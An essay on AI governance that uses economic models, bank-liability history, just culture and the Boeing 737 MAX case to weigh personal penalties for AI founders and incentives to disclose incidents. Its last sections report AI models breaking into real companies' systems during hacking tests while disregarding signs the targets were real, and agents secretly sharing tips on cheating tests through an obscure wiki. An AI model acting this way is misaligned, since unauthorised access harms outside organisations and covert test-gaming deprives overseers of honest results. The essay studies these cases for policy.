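*Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives an example of how discipline inside a company can fail. An employee has a 4% chance of causing $500,000 of harm if careless and a 1% chance if careful. Being careful costs the employee $2,000 worth of effort but reduces the expected harm by $15,000, so it is clearly worthwhile.

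The worst the company can do after an accident is withhold the employee's pay, about $32,300. Carelessness raises the chance of losing that pay by three percentage points, an expected loss of about $970. This is less than the $2,000 of effort that being careful requires, so the employee is careless even though the company pays for every accident in full.

If the state can also fine the employee $100,000, carelessness costs the employee about $4,000 on average, so they take care. The company also benefits because accidents become rarer. If courts reduce the company's liability by the amount of the fine, its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $37,000, even though it has to pay higher wages to people who might be fined. The state can collect more than an employer can because the threat of jail for not paying a criminal fine gives people a strong reason to find or borrow the money.

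Companies can give employees more reason to be careful by paying them above the market wage, so that they have more to lose if dismissed. In *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, Shavell (1997) imagines a power company that pays a nuclear plant operator $70,000 when the market wage is $50,000. The company may still pay less than would be best for society, because the extra wages are a cost to the company but only a transfer of money within society.

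These remedies depend on someone in the company being willing and able to punish the person who took the risk. A board can punish a head of safety, but not a founder who can replace the board.

### When the company can't pay

Lawyers and economists call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. They will take too little care, and they will take up dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

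Suppose an AI company has a model ready, and delaying its release for more safety work would cost $8 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion harm from 2% to 1%. The delay would prevent $10 million of expected harm, so it is worth it to society. But if the company can lose at most $300 million, the delay saves it only $3 million in expected losses, so it releases the model.

Raising the fine would not help, since the company already stands to lose everything. A negligence rule would help a little. If a company that had delayed owed nothing after an accident, delay would remove the whole 2% chance of losing $300 million. That is worth $6 million, which is still less than $8 million.

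A founder who owns 10% of the company bears $0.8 million of the cost of the delay and saves $0.3 million, so the founder also prefers to release. To change the decision, a personal penalty has to make up the missing $0.5 million. Since delay reduces the chance of the harm by only one percentage point, the penalty must be $50 million. The general formula is:

penalty = stake × (cost of delay − cut in risk × company's assets) ÷ (cut in risk × chance that a penalty follows the harm)

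The $50 million figure holds only if every harm leads to a penalty. If only one harm in five does, the founder has to face a penalty of $250 million. The rate may be even lower. Two of Britain's 30 closed investigations of senior managers have led to penalties, and at that rate the figure would be $750 million.

| Who decides | Cost of delay | Expected loss that delay avoids | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
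| Society | $8 million | $10 million | Delay |
| Company that can lose $300 million | $8 million | $3 million | Release |
| Founder with 10% and no personal penalty | $0.8 million | $0.3 million | Release |
| Founder facing a certain $50 million penalty | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | Just enough to delay |
| The same founder with full insurance | $0.8 million | $0.3 million | Release |

A founder's shares give the founder a reason to avoid losses to shareholders, but not the $700 million in losses that victims would never recover. If the company could pay the full $1 billion, the founder would save $1 million by delaying, and would do so even without a personal penalty.

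Polinsky and Shavell would make companies strictly liable and employees liable only if they were careless. In this example, a founder who delayed would face no penalty, and one who didn't would face a 2% chance of a penalty. The penalty needed would therefore fall by half, to $25 million. The rule would also cost a careful founder nothing, at least if courts made no mistakes.

Competition can make the required penalty much larger. Suppose losing a month to a rival would cost the company $50 million, most of which the rival would gain. Society would then lose little from the delay, but the founder's penalty would have to be $470 million. Florida's account of the GPT-4o launch describes roughly this situation.

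### Who ends up paying the founder's penalty

The $50 million penalty works only if the founder pays it personally. Indemnification shifts the cost to the company, and directors' and officers' insurance shifts it to an insurer.

Indemnification does not protect the founder after a $1 billion harm, because the company in this example has no money left to reimburse anyone. But indemnification can still undermine a personal penalty after a smaller accident, because a solvent company will reimburse the founder. The penalty then works like an extra fine on the company.

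Insurance still pays out if the company collapses. Insuring the founder for $50 million against a 2% risk would cost about $1 million, plus the insurer's margin. The company can afford this because releasing the model early leaves it $5 million better off, and the insured founder again prefers to release. The shareholders want this too, because a judgment-proof company gains when nothing discourages its founder. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, by contrast, the company gains when the state fines its careless staff.

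Unlike reimbursing a founder for a penalty, raising the founder's salary leaves the reason to be careful in place. A founder who faces a 1% chance of a $50 million penalty might ask for another $500,000 in salary, and would receive it whether or not the harm happened.

US law only partly restricts companies from reimbursing officers for personal liability. Delaware generally does not let a company reimburse damages that an officer owes to the company itself, but it allows the company to insure against them. Insurance policies usually exclude deliberate fraud only after a final court ruling, so an officer who settles can often keep the coverage. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is stricter and forbids firms from paying fines it imposes on their directors or employees. A law that imposed personal penalties on AI founders would need a similar rule that also covered insurance.

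Insurance can also make companies more careful if the insurer can check their safety work. Suppose the AI company had to insure against the full $1 billion. An insurer that checked the safety work would charge about $20 million for an immediate release and $10 million for a delayed one, so the company would spend $8 million on the delay to save $10 million in premiums. If the insurer couldn't tell the difference, it would charge the same premium either way, and the company would have even less reason to delay than it had without insurance, because its own $300 million would no longer be at risk. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) reaches the same conclusion about compulsory cover in general.

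An insurer can easily confirm that an AI company ran its planned tests, but it is much harder to judge whether the tests were any good. Companies also won't buy this much insurance voluntarily, since 70% of it would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Requiring developers to hold $1 billion in assets would avoid the problem of judging tests, but it would also keep out start-ups that could pay for the average harm they cause but not the worst.

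### Bans and prison

The founder may be judgment-proof too. The 10% stake was worth at most about $30 million before the accident and nothing afterwards, so a founder without other wealth could never pay $50 million. For people who cannot pay a large enough fine, Polinsky and Shavell allow for prison if the social cost of imprisonment is low enough. A founder also cannot transfer a prison sentence or an industry ban to an insurer.

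Prison has limits as a deterrent that are easy to miss in the models. If delay cuts the chance of harm by one percentage point, and one harm in five leads to a one-year sentence, delay spares the founder in the example about 18 hours in prison on average. To choose delay, the founder would have to value a year of freedom at $250 million. Longer sentences would raise the average time in prison, but Arlen and Kraakman point out that a long sentence for a fairly minor offence seems unjust, even if prosecutors rarely catch anyone. They also cite evidence that people respond more to a likely small penalty than to an unlikely large one.

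A ban may deter a founder who mainly wants to keep building AI, and it costs less than prison. But the founder keeps their shares, and a ban has little effect in an industry without licences.

Regulators could deter far more with a modest penalty by punishing the skipped precaution instead of the harm. In the example, the founder gains $0.5 million by skipping the delay. If the law required the safety work and inspectors caught half of the founders who skipped it, a $1 million penalty would offset that gain on average. Regulators must know in advance which precautions to require, so this method does little about dangers that nobody has identified.

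### Bankers whose wives' property was safe

In the nineteenth century, creditors could often take property that a debtor's wife had brought to the marriage. New England states passed laws that protected this property, but only for couples who married afterwards. Two bankers in the same town could therefore run similar banks while having different amounts to lose. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used this difference to study banks between 1867 and 1880.

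Banks whose managers had married after the passage of a law that reduced their personal liability borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest where the law had reduced the banker's liability the most.

Bankers did not marry at random, and those who married later may have been younger or more willing to take risks. But it is unlikely that the biggest risk-takers were also the ones whose liability had fallen most, unless such men sought out rich wives. This evidence is the closest to the case of an AI founder because it concerns the decision-makers' personal wealth. It also suggests that sheltering assets, which a founder can now do with trusts, weakens deterrence.

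### Shareholders who could lose twice

Until the 1930s, shareholders in most US banks had double liability. If a bank failed, someone who held a $100 share could lose the share and owe the bank's creditors up to another $100. Some states gave shareholders of state-regulated banks ordinary limited liability instead.

*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size during the Great Depression. It matched neighbouring areas in eight pairs, each within one Federal Reserve district so that both areas had the same regional central bank. Banks with limited liability were 29% more likely to close, be taken over or need rescue capital than banks whose shareholders faced greater liability. They were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over. The result held when the researchers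 used nationally regulated banks, which all had double liability, to adjust for differences between local economies.

The difference doesn't show up in the banks' accounts before the crash. In 1928 the banks with limited liability didn't hold less cash than the others or borrow more relative to their capital. They may have made riskier loans, which the accounts don't show, or taken bigger risks to try to recover after their first losses.

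Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018) are more sceptical in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*. They compared state-regulated banks in New York, which had double liability, with those in New Jersey, which had limited liability, again using national banks as a control. Judging by cash and capital, they found no sign that double liability reduced risk before the Depression. During the Depression, however, banks with limited liability lost deposits faster, by an extra 2.75 percentage points every six months.

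Their explanation is that double liability protected depositors as well as frightening shareholders. Depositors who expected shareholders to pay had less reason to watch the bank and withdraw money at the first bad news, which removed one check on risky lending. Some banks with double liability may therefore have survived because their depositors stayed calm, even if their managers were no more careful. Aldunate and colleagues reply that banks lost deposits because they were already in worse health. The two studies agree about the accounts before the crash, but neither could directly measure how careful the managers were.

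Aldunate suspects that double liability worked mainly because bank managers and directors owned many of the shares. Many ordinary shareholders who had no part in running the failed banks still had to pay during the Depression, and their anger helped end the system after 1933. Both points favour penalising the people who control a company rather than everyone who invested in it.

### Nevada's shield for officers

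In 2001 Nevada reduced the personal liability of company leaders. Unless a company chose otherwise, its directors and officers no longer owed damages for breaching their duties to it, except for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. The change applied without a shareholder vote, according to *Litigation Risk and Debt Contracting* (2021), a study of how it affected company loans.

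Donelson and Yust (2014), in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, compared changes at companies incorporated in Nevada with changes at those incorporated elsewhere. After the law, Nevada companies lost value, especially those whose shareholders already had weak protection. Chief executives' pay depended less on performance, and operating results got worse. Nevada companies also had to correct errors in their accounts more often, the finding that looks most like carelessness.

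Eldar (2017), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value*, argues that the study rests on limited data and a mistaken reading of the law. He also cites Litvak's finding that the stock market valued Nevada companies more highly, relative to their assets, than companies elsewhere. Such comparisons are hard because companies choose where to incorporate. Barzuza (2012) found data consistent with some companies choosing Nevada so that insiders could take more for themselves. Comparing changes over time removes any constant difference between such companies and the rest, but it may not remove the effects of the Enron scandal and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which came just after the law and may have hit weaker companies hardest.

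Even if Donelson and Yust are right, their findings concern harm to shareholders. Nevada's law did not stop injured outsiders from suing an officer who had taken part in a wrong. The threat of shareholder lawsuits might lead a founder to run the company better for its owners, who in the worked example want an early release.

Nevada has since extended its protection to controlling shareholders, and Texas lets companies adopt a similar shield, according to *Nevada v. Delaware* (2026). A founder who controls a company therefore has some choice over how much liability to face. Because a company can change its state of incorporation fairly easily, legislators who want personal penalties to work should base them on where the company sells its product, as the EU and California do with their AI rules.

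### What could go wrong with personal penalties

#### Founders may become too cautious

Suppose a legislature sets the penalty at $250 million because it expects only one harm in five to be punished, but prosecutors then punish every one. The founder in the example would accept a delay costing the company up to $28 million to prevent $10 million of expected harm. Shavell notes that risk-averse people with plenty to lose will probably take too much care even when the penalty equals the harm.

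Making the founder personally liable for all the company's unpaid damages would be worse. A founder who owns 10% of the company would bear 10% of the cost of a delay but all of the remaining $700 million in damages, and so would accept a delay costing up to $73 million. A founder liable for only 10% of the unpaid damages would bear the same share of the costs and the harm, and would choose the delay only when it was worth it to society. Old bank laws were closer to this because they charged shareholders in proportion to their shares.

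A founder who isn't personally liable after taking reasonable care has less reason to be too cautious, but only if the standard of care is clear, which it isn't yet for AI. Caution also has a downside that the founder may not notice, since patients or businesses that would have used a delayed model usually can't sue over the delay.

#### Good candidates may turn the job down

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company whose staff risk personal fines pays them more to compensate, so a 1% chance of a $100,000 fine adds $1,000 to the wage bill. In practice, a careful head of safety may refuse a post that could ruin them, leaving it to someone who underestimates the risk or has nothing to lose. Economists had a similar worry that double liability for bank shareholders might leave the shares with people too poor to pay, but Aldunate and colleagues report that the evidence doesn't support that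 worry.

This objection is much weaker for founders, who are rarely choosing between job offers and stand to gain far more than their staff. It is a good reason to put the heaviest penalties on the person who makes the release decision, and lighter ones, if any, on the people who advise.

#### Companies may produce paperwork

A leader who can escape a penalty by showing that they took reasonable steps will want records of those steps, whether or not the steps improved anything. The staff certificates that British financial firms complained about are an example. Regulators can check that a meeting took place much more easily than they can check that anyone listened to the objections raised there, so regulators who rely on records will tend to reward companies for holding meetings.

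Larger company fines do not solve this problem. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on professional firms, such as Enron's auditor Arthur Andersen, can discourage monitoring and weaken compliance.

#### A fine may be small compared with the founder's wealth

A rich founder can pay a large penalty, but usually also has more to gain from taking risks. For the founder described earlier, who would gain $7.5 billion from an early release, a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of a $50 million penalty costs only $500,000 on average. To deter such founders, penalties would have to grow with the founder's stake and with the value of releasing early, and very few existing fines on executives do.

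### From banks to AI companies

Like nineteenth-century bankers, many AI founders own large parts of the companies they run. Ownership of most large public companies is more spread out, so Aldunate doubts that shareholder liability would work as well today. By contrast, the merger of Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI in February 2026 created a business worth about $1.25 trillion and brought xAI's legal risks into a company that its founder controls, as The D&O Diary, an insurance blog, observed. The comparison with bankers is weaker for a chief executive with few shares, who may care more about prestige or the mission than about money.

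Bankers also knew they could reduce risk by lending to better borrowers and holding more cash, and a failure usually became visible within a few years. An AI founder often can't tell whether another month of testing would cut the risk from 2% to 1% or leave it unchanged. Personal penalties should therefore most affect choices where the safer option is obvious, such as finishing a planned test. They will probably do little to prevent failures that the company's own experts didn't expect.

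Collecting the money was also simpler in banking. When a bank with double liability failed, the supervisor could charge each shareholder up to a fixed maximum without having to prove that anyone had been careless. The families suing Sam Altman have to prove much more, so a founder can reasonably take the threat of such a lawsuit less seriously.

The effect that Anderson and colleagues found may be weaker for AI. Depositors had been one of the checks on a bank, and they could monitor it less closely because shareholders stood behind their money. A company whose systems an AI agent breaks into was never in a position to monitor the developer, so protecting that company doesn't remove a check on the developer.

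Researchers probably can't repeat the bank studies on AI companies. Thousands of banks operated side by side under different liability rules, and enough failed for researchers to see the differences. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they release them in every state at once.

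## Does blame make organisations hide their mistakes?

A penalty can deter only if someone finds out what went wrong, and a company's own staff are usually the first to know. If they expect punishment for a mistake, they have a reason to keep quiet about it. A hospital study suggests that many staff do keep quiet. For 50 years, US aviation authorities have offered pilots partial immunity in exchange for reports.

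The argument that blame makes organisations hide their mistakes doesn't justify sparing a leader who ignored a warning. Yet after two Boeing airliners crashed, prosecutors charged a technical pilot but no executives. In 2026 several AI companies admitted that their models had broken into outsiders' computers during tests, most of them after journalists had found out.

### The hospital units that reported more errors

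In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson studied whether better hospital teams make fewer mistakes with drugs. For six months, trained investigators counted drug errors in eight units across two hospitals, using patients' charts and what staff told them. Edmondson separately surveyed staff about their manager and how well they worked together.

Amy Edmondson's 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, reported that hospital units with better leadership and working relationships had more recorded errors, the opposite of what she had expected. The highest rate of recorded errors was about ten times the lowest.

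Edmondson suspected that the better-led units were more willing to talk about errors. To check, a research assistant who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results observed the units and interviewed staff. He ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the ranking by recorded errors. In one of the less open units, a nurse said that "heads will roll". In the open units, staff treated some error as normal and told the manager about it.

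The study covered only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each had made, so the better-led units may actually have made more. But the study gives good reason to distrust a low count of reported incidents. A regulator who fines the AI company with the most reports could be fining the one that searches most thoroughly for problems.

### Just culture

Safety specialists call the usual response to this problem just culture. The psychologist James Reason described it in 1997, and in 2001 David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, turned it into practical rules for hospitals. Marx judges people by the choice they made, whatever damage followed:

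- A nurse who misreads a label has made an honest error. The hospital supports the nurse and redesigns the label.
- A nurse who skips a second check because everyone on the ward does so has drifted into a bad habit. The manager coaches the nurse and asks why staff think the check is pointless.
- A nurse who knows that skipping the check puts a patient in serious danger, and skips it anyway, is reckless. The hospital disciplines the nurse.

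Reason also recommended asking whether another competent person in the same position could easily have made the same mistake. If so, dismissing the person who made it won't prevent another accident.

Somebody still has to decide whether an act was an error or reckless, and that person is often a manager whose own decisions contributed to the accident. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that who makes this decision matters more than where they draw the line.

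### Immunity for pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks before, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 the space agency NASA has collected the reports. NASA removes the names before adding the reports to a public database. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have sent in more than two million reports.

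The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people. It may still learn of a violation in some other way, such as from radar, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if:

1. the violation was inadvertent;
2. it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
3. the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the past five years; and
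4. the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached, so the programme mainly collects near misses.

Because reporting is voluntary, researchers can't use the database to work out how often a type of incident happens. NASA also can't order an airline to fix anything. The immunity covers individuals, so it gives little guidance on how to treat a company that reports its own failures.

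### Leaders who ignore warnings

Defenders of personal accountability can accept all this and still want to punish executives. A pilot who confesses to a slip often gives the authorities information they could not get elsewhere. But when a chief executive reads a warning and does nothing, the warning already exists, and the staff who wrote it have nothing to fear from a penalty on the chief executive. They may even be more willing to write the next one if they see that leaders have to act on it.

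A leader who risks punishment for ignoring warnings may prefer not to receive them, unless the law also expects leaders to look for problems, as the *Park* doctrine does. For AI executives, that duty would have to include maintaining a reliable way for people to report problems to them.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. A Lion Air flight crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019.

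On both flights, a false sensor reading set off MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when it seemed to be pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two, and it kept pushing the nose down while the crews tried to pull it up. Boeing had told airline pilots almost nothing about MCAS.

#### What investigators found

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the software's design, a badly calibrated sensor, poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. The majority staff of the US House transportation committee spent 18 months examining Boeing and the FAA. In their September 2020 report, they blamed faulty engineering assumptions, secrecy among Boeing's managers and very weak oversight by the FAA.

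The committee staff found that people inside Boeing had noticed the danger. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

The company also had a commercial reason to play the software down. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots who already flew the 737 needed simulator training for the MAX.

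The committee staff also published a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. Of those who replied, 39% said they had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Such pressure can keep bad news from the regulator even when nobody orders a cover-up.

#### The trial of Mark Forkner

Mark Forkner was the MAX's chief technical pilot, and his team dealt with the FAA group that decided what training pilots would need. In early 2016 he asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing's engineers then extended the software to work at much lower speeds. That November Forkner discovered the change in a simulator and told a colleague in a chat message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

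In October 2021 a federal grand jury in Texas indicted him for fraud. Prosecutors said he had hidden the change from the FAA to help Boeing avoid expensive training requirements. His lawyers replied that the engineers had never told him about it, that he had thought the simulator was faulty, and that the government wanted a scapegoat. A judge threw out two of the six counts. In March 2022, after a four-day trial, the jury took less than two hours to acquit him of the rest.

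The prosecution's best evidence was Forkner's frank message to a colleague. Although he was acquitted, engineers at other companies could reasonably conclude that they should stop putting such things in writing. If his lawyers' account is correct, he also could not have told the FAA the truth in early 2016, because nobody had told him what it was.

#### What happened to the company and its chief executives

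No other Boeing employee faced criminal charges over the crashes. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million criminal fine, to avoid prosecution. Prosecutors stated in that agreement that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. They later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, but Boeing agreed to a new $1.1 billion settlement, and a judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request.

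Boeing's board dismissed Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, in December 2019. He left with shares and pension benefits worth about $62 million. In 2022, without admitting or denying wrongdoing, he paid $1 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission claims that he had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after the crashes. His successor, David Calhoun, left in 2024, the year a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Calhoun's pay for 2023 was about $33 million.

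Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety and settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

None of this proves that Muilenburg committed a crime. Prosecutors must show what a defendant knew, and a technical pilot who deals with the regulator leaves clearer evidence of that than an executive who sets deadlines and budgets. A duty to take reasonable steps, like the one British bankers have, would have let a regulator ask Muilenburg how he made sure that safety concerns reached him.

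### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company that built it. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France flight 447, who lost control in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected.

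The 737 MAX pilots fit the description well, since early commentary suggested they should simply have followed the checklist for a runaway stabiliser. Forkner fits it less well, because he was on the ground and had dealt with the regulator himself, but he too had no say over the software's design and faced the heaviest personal risk. In Tempe, prosecutors charged the self-driving car's backup driver, who had been distracted, but a person can be at fault and still receive far more than their share of the blame.

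Blaming the person nearest to a failure also means the organisation hears about fewer safety problems. Operators are usually the first to see a system misbehave, and they will report less if their reports are likely to be used against them. An AI company that employs people to approve an agent's actions should expect the same, especially if those people have only seconds to decide and no authority to stop the agent permanently.

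### How lawsuits can discourage testing

The threat of damages can have a similar effect on a whole company. According to the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a company that looks for dangers in its product creates evidence against itself. Suppose a developer tests whether its chatbot encourages delusions and finds that it sometimes does. If a user is later harmed, the family can use the results to show that the chatbot can cause such harm and that the company knew. Proof that the company knew can also lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to punish the defendant. The developer can cite the tests as proof of care, but it may decide that not testing is safer.

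Makers of cars and many chemicals have the same temptation, but regulators can order them to test and report. AI developers face much weaker rules. They also employ most of the people who understand the technology, so society depends on them to find the risks. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks that relying on damages alone is inadequate for frontier AI and in some ways harmful. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that it was too early for detailed safety rules and that lawsuits were the better tool. He changed his mind because dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

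Strict liability, which makes developers pay without proof of fault, would not solve the problem, he argues. Evidence of knowledge would still raise the damages, and evidence that the model caused the harm would be even more costly to the company, because the victim would need to prove little else. For example, a developer may be able to either run a model on its own servers, which log what users do, or let anyone download it. If someone uses the downloaded version in a cyberattack, the victim will struggle to prove which model was involved. Under a negligence rule, but not under strict liability, the developer has to weigh this advantage against the risk that a jury will find the release careless.

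Lawsuits also bring information out. A family that has to prove carelessness will search the company's records, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the resulting harm to a company's reputation can deter it more than having to pay compensation. The families suing OpenAI have already publicly alleged that Sam Altman overruled his safety staff.

Experience in medicine suggests that admitting mistakes can cost companies less than they fear. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the care had been at fault. A 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.75. The study had no comparison group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. Patients also often know that something has gone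 wrong, while victims of an AI intrusion may not.

### Why AI companies disclosed their models' break-ins

The incidents of 2026 are the best available test of Ramakrishnan's argument. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, according to its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It checked 141,006 test runs and within a day had found three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. It published the account on 30 July.

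The tests were hacking exercises that an outside contractor, Irregular, had built around fictional companies. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one case, a fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude extracted credentials and accessed several hundred rows of the real company's data. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything, so without the search they might never have known.

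Anthropic wrote that, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own, though it could easily have blamed Irregular. But its post also listed the ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, and called its own closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model.

Anthropic withdrew that milder reading in September. While preparing records for METR, the non-profit evaluator, it had found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. After studying the three original cases more closely, it concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. It also gave METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation. Anthropic probably learned more because it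 published early and then gave outsiders access.

Meta and Google behaved differently. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, Meta confirmed in early August that its model had broken into another company during a test by Irregular, after the news site The Information had reported the break-in. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts.

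Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had the story. Irregular says it notified the relevant labs in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*), and Google says it told the affected companies (Thubron, 2026, *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*). Google said it had not told the public because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it realised that the target was real (Willison, 2026). By that reasoning, the public would rarely hear about near misses, which are what NASA's programme collects.

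OpenAI, whose July report had prompted Anthropic's search, kept quiet about another incident, in which its agents spent about two months swapping tips on cheating in tests through a little-used German programming wiki. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. The company pointed out that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour. On 16 September it published its own, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying conduct by its models.

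No US law required any of these disclosures. Journalists prompted three of them, and a rival's announcement prompted Anthropic's. The rival's announcement may have exposed the others too, because Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July and Irregular notified the labs around the same time.

This pattern fits Ramakrishnan's argument, but it doesn't prove that fear of lawsuits kept anyone quiet. Bad publicity alone would be reason enough to stay quiet. Anthropic looked for problems despite the legal risk. However, disclosing a problem is easier after another company has done so, and any of the companies that used Irregular's tests might have exposed the problem first.

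Being candid may still have drawn regulators' attention. The Federal Trade Commission sent its October subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had published the most about their incidents. The agency may have chosen them because they are the two leading developers, but an executive at another company could conclude that it's safer to say less.

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days. The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI sent a report about the wiki, but not when. These reports go to regulators, not the public, as TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains. Model misconduct that causes no measurable harm also doesn't fit neatly into any reporting category. In an August letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt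 Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure obligations that would cover model testing.

### Whistleblowers and resignations

When a company stays silent, the public depends on its employees to report problems. California's SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), describing the bill shortly before it passed, said it covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's disclosure rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous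 internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

Several people who might know about a break-in fall outside these protections. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, so it wouldn't help an employee of a testing firm such as Irregular. A product engineer with no safety duties would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. Keeping quiet about a harmless intrusion probably isn't illegal, given the state's narrow definition of a reportable incident. These protections also don't cover people who go to the press, which is how the public learned about the incidents at Meta, Google and the German wiki.

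OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the researchers say the company punished them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Both accounts could be true, since raising an alarm often requires sharing confidential material. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the researchers' letter warned of a "chilling" effect on colleagues. That effect doesn't depend on who is right, because staff who can't tell why a colleague lost their job will tend to be careful about speaking out.

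Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the dismissals show AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is a little too strong, because reporters uncovered a lot that summer. But they needed sources, and the dismissals could make sources harder to find.

Other researchers resign in public. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, partly, he said, because the people building AI sincerely believe that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Senators were already negotiating a law that would require AI companies to take reasonable precautions, and his departure added to the alarm, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan. A resignation draws attention to a general worry, but regulators rarely learn from it which safeguard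 failed. Resigning also cuts the person off from the evidence and leaves the company without someone who might have objected to the next release.

### Punishing concealment without punishing candour

Suppose an AI company finds that its agent broke into someone's computer. Telling a regulator would cost the company $2 million in repairs and lost business. If it says nothing, there is a one in five chance that outsiders will find out. Silence is cheaper on average unless getting caught costs more than $10 million in total. If protection for whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to one in two, that threshold would fall to $4 million. Protecting whistleblowers lets a legislature deter concealment with smaller penalties.

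If the law penalises only concealment, a company can avoid the penalty by never searching its records. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer harms someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. He also suggests making officers and directors personally liable if their company causes a catastrophe without having employed independent investigators, which would give a founder a personal reason to let outsiders investigate. But he doubts that these changes would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt. The extra damages also depend on a successful lawsuit, so they would not apply to a near miss like Google's.

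The aviation rules are a better model for near misses. A legislature could require developers to report every intrusion by a model, harmful or not, within ten days, and waive regulatory fines for companies that do so, unless the conduct was reckless. The waiver shouldn't reduce what the company owes victims, who never agreed to take part in the test.

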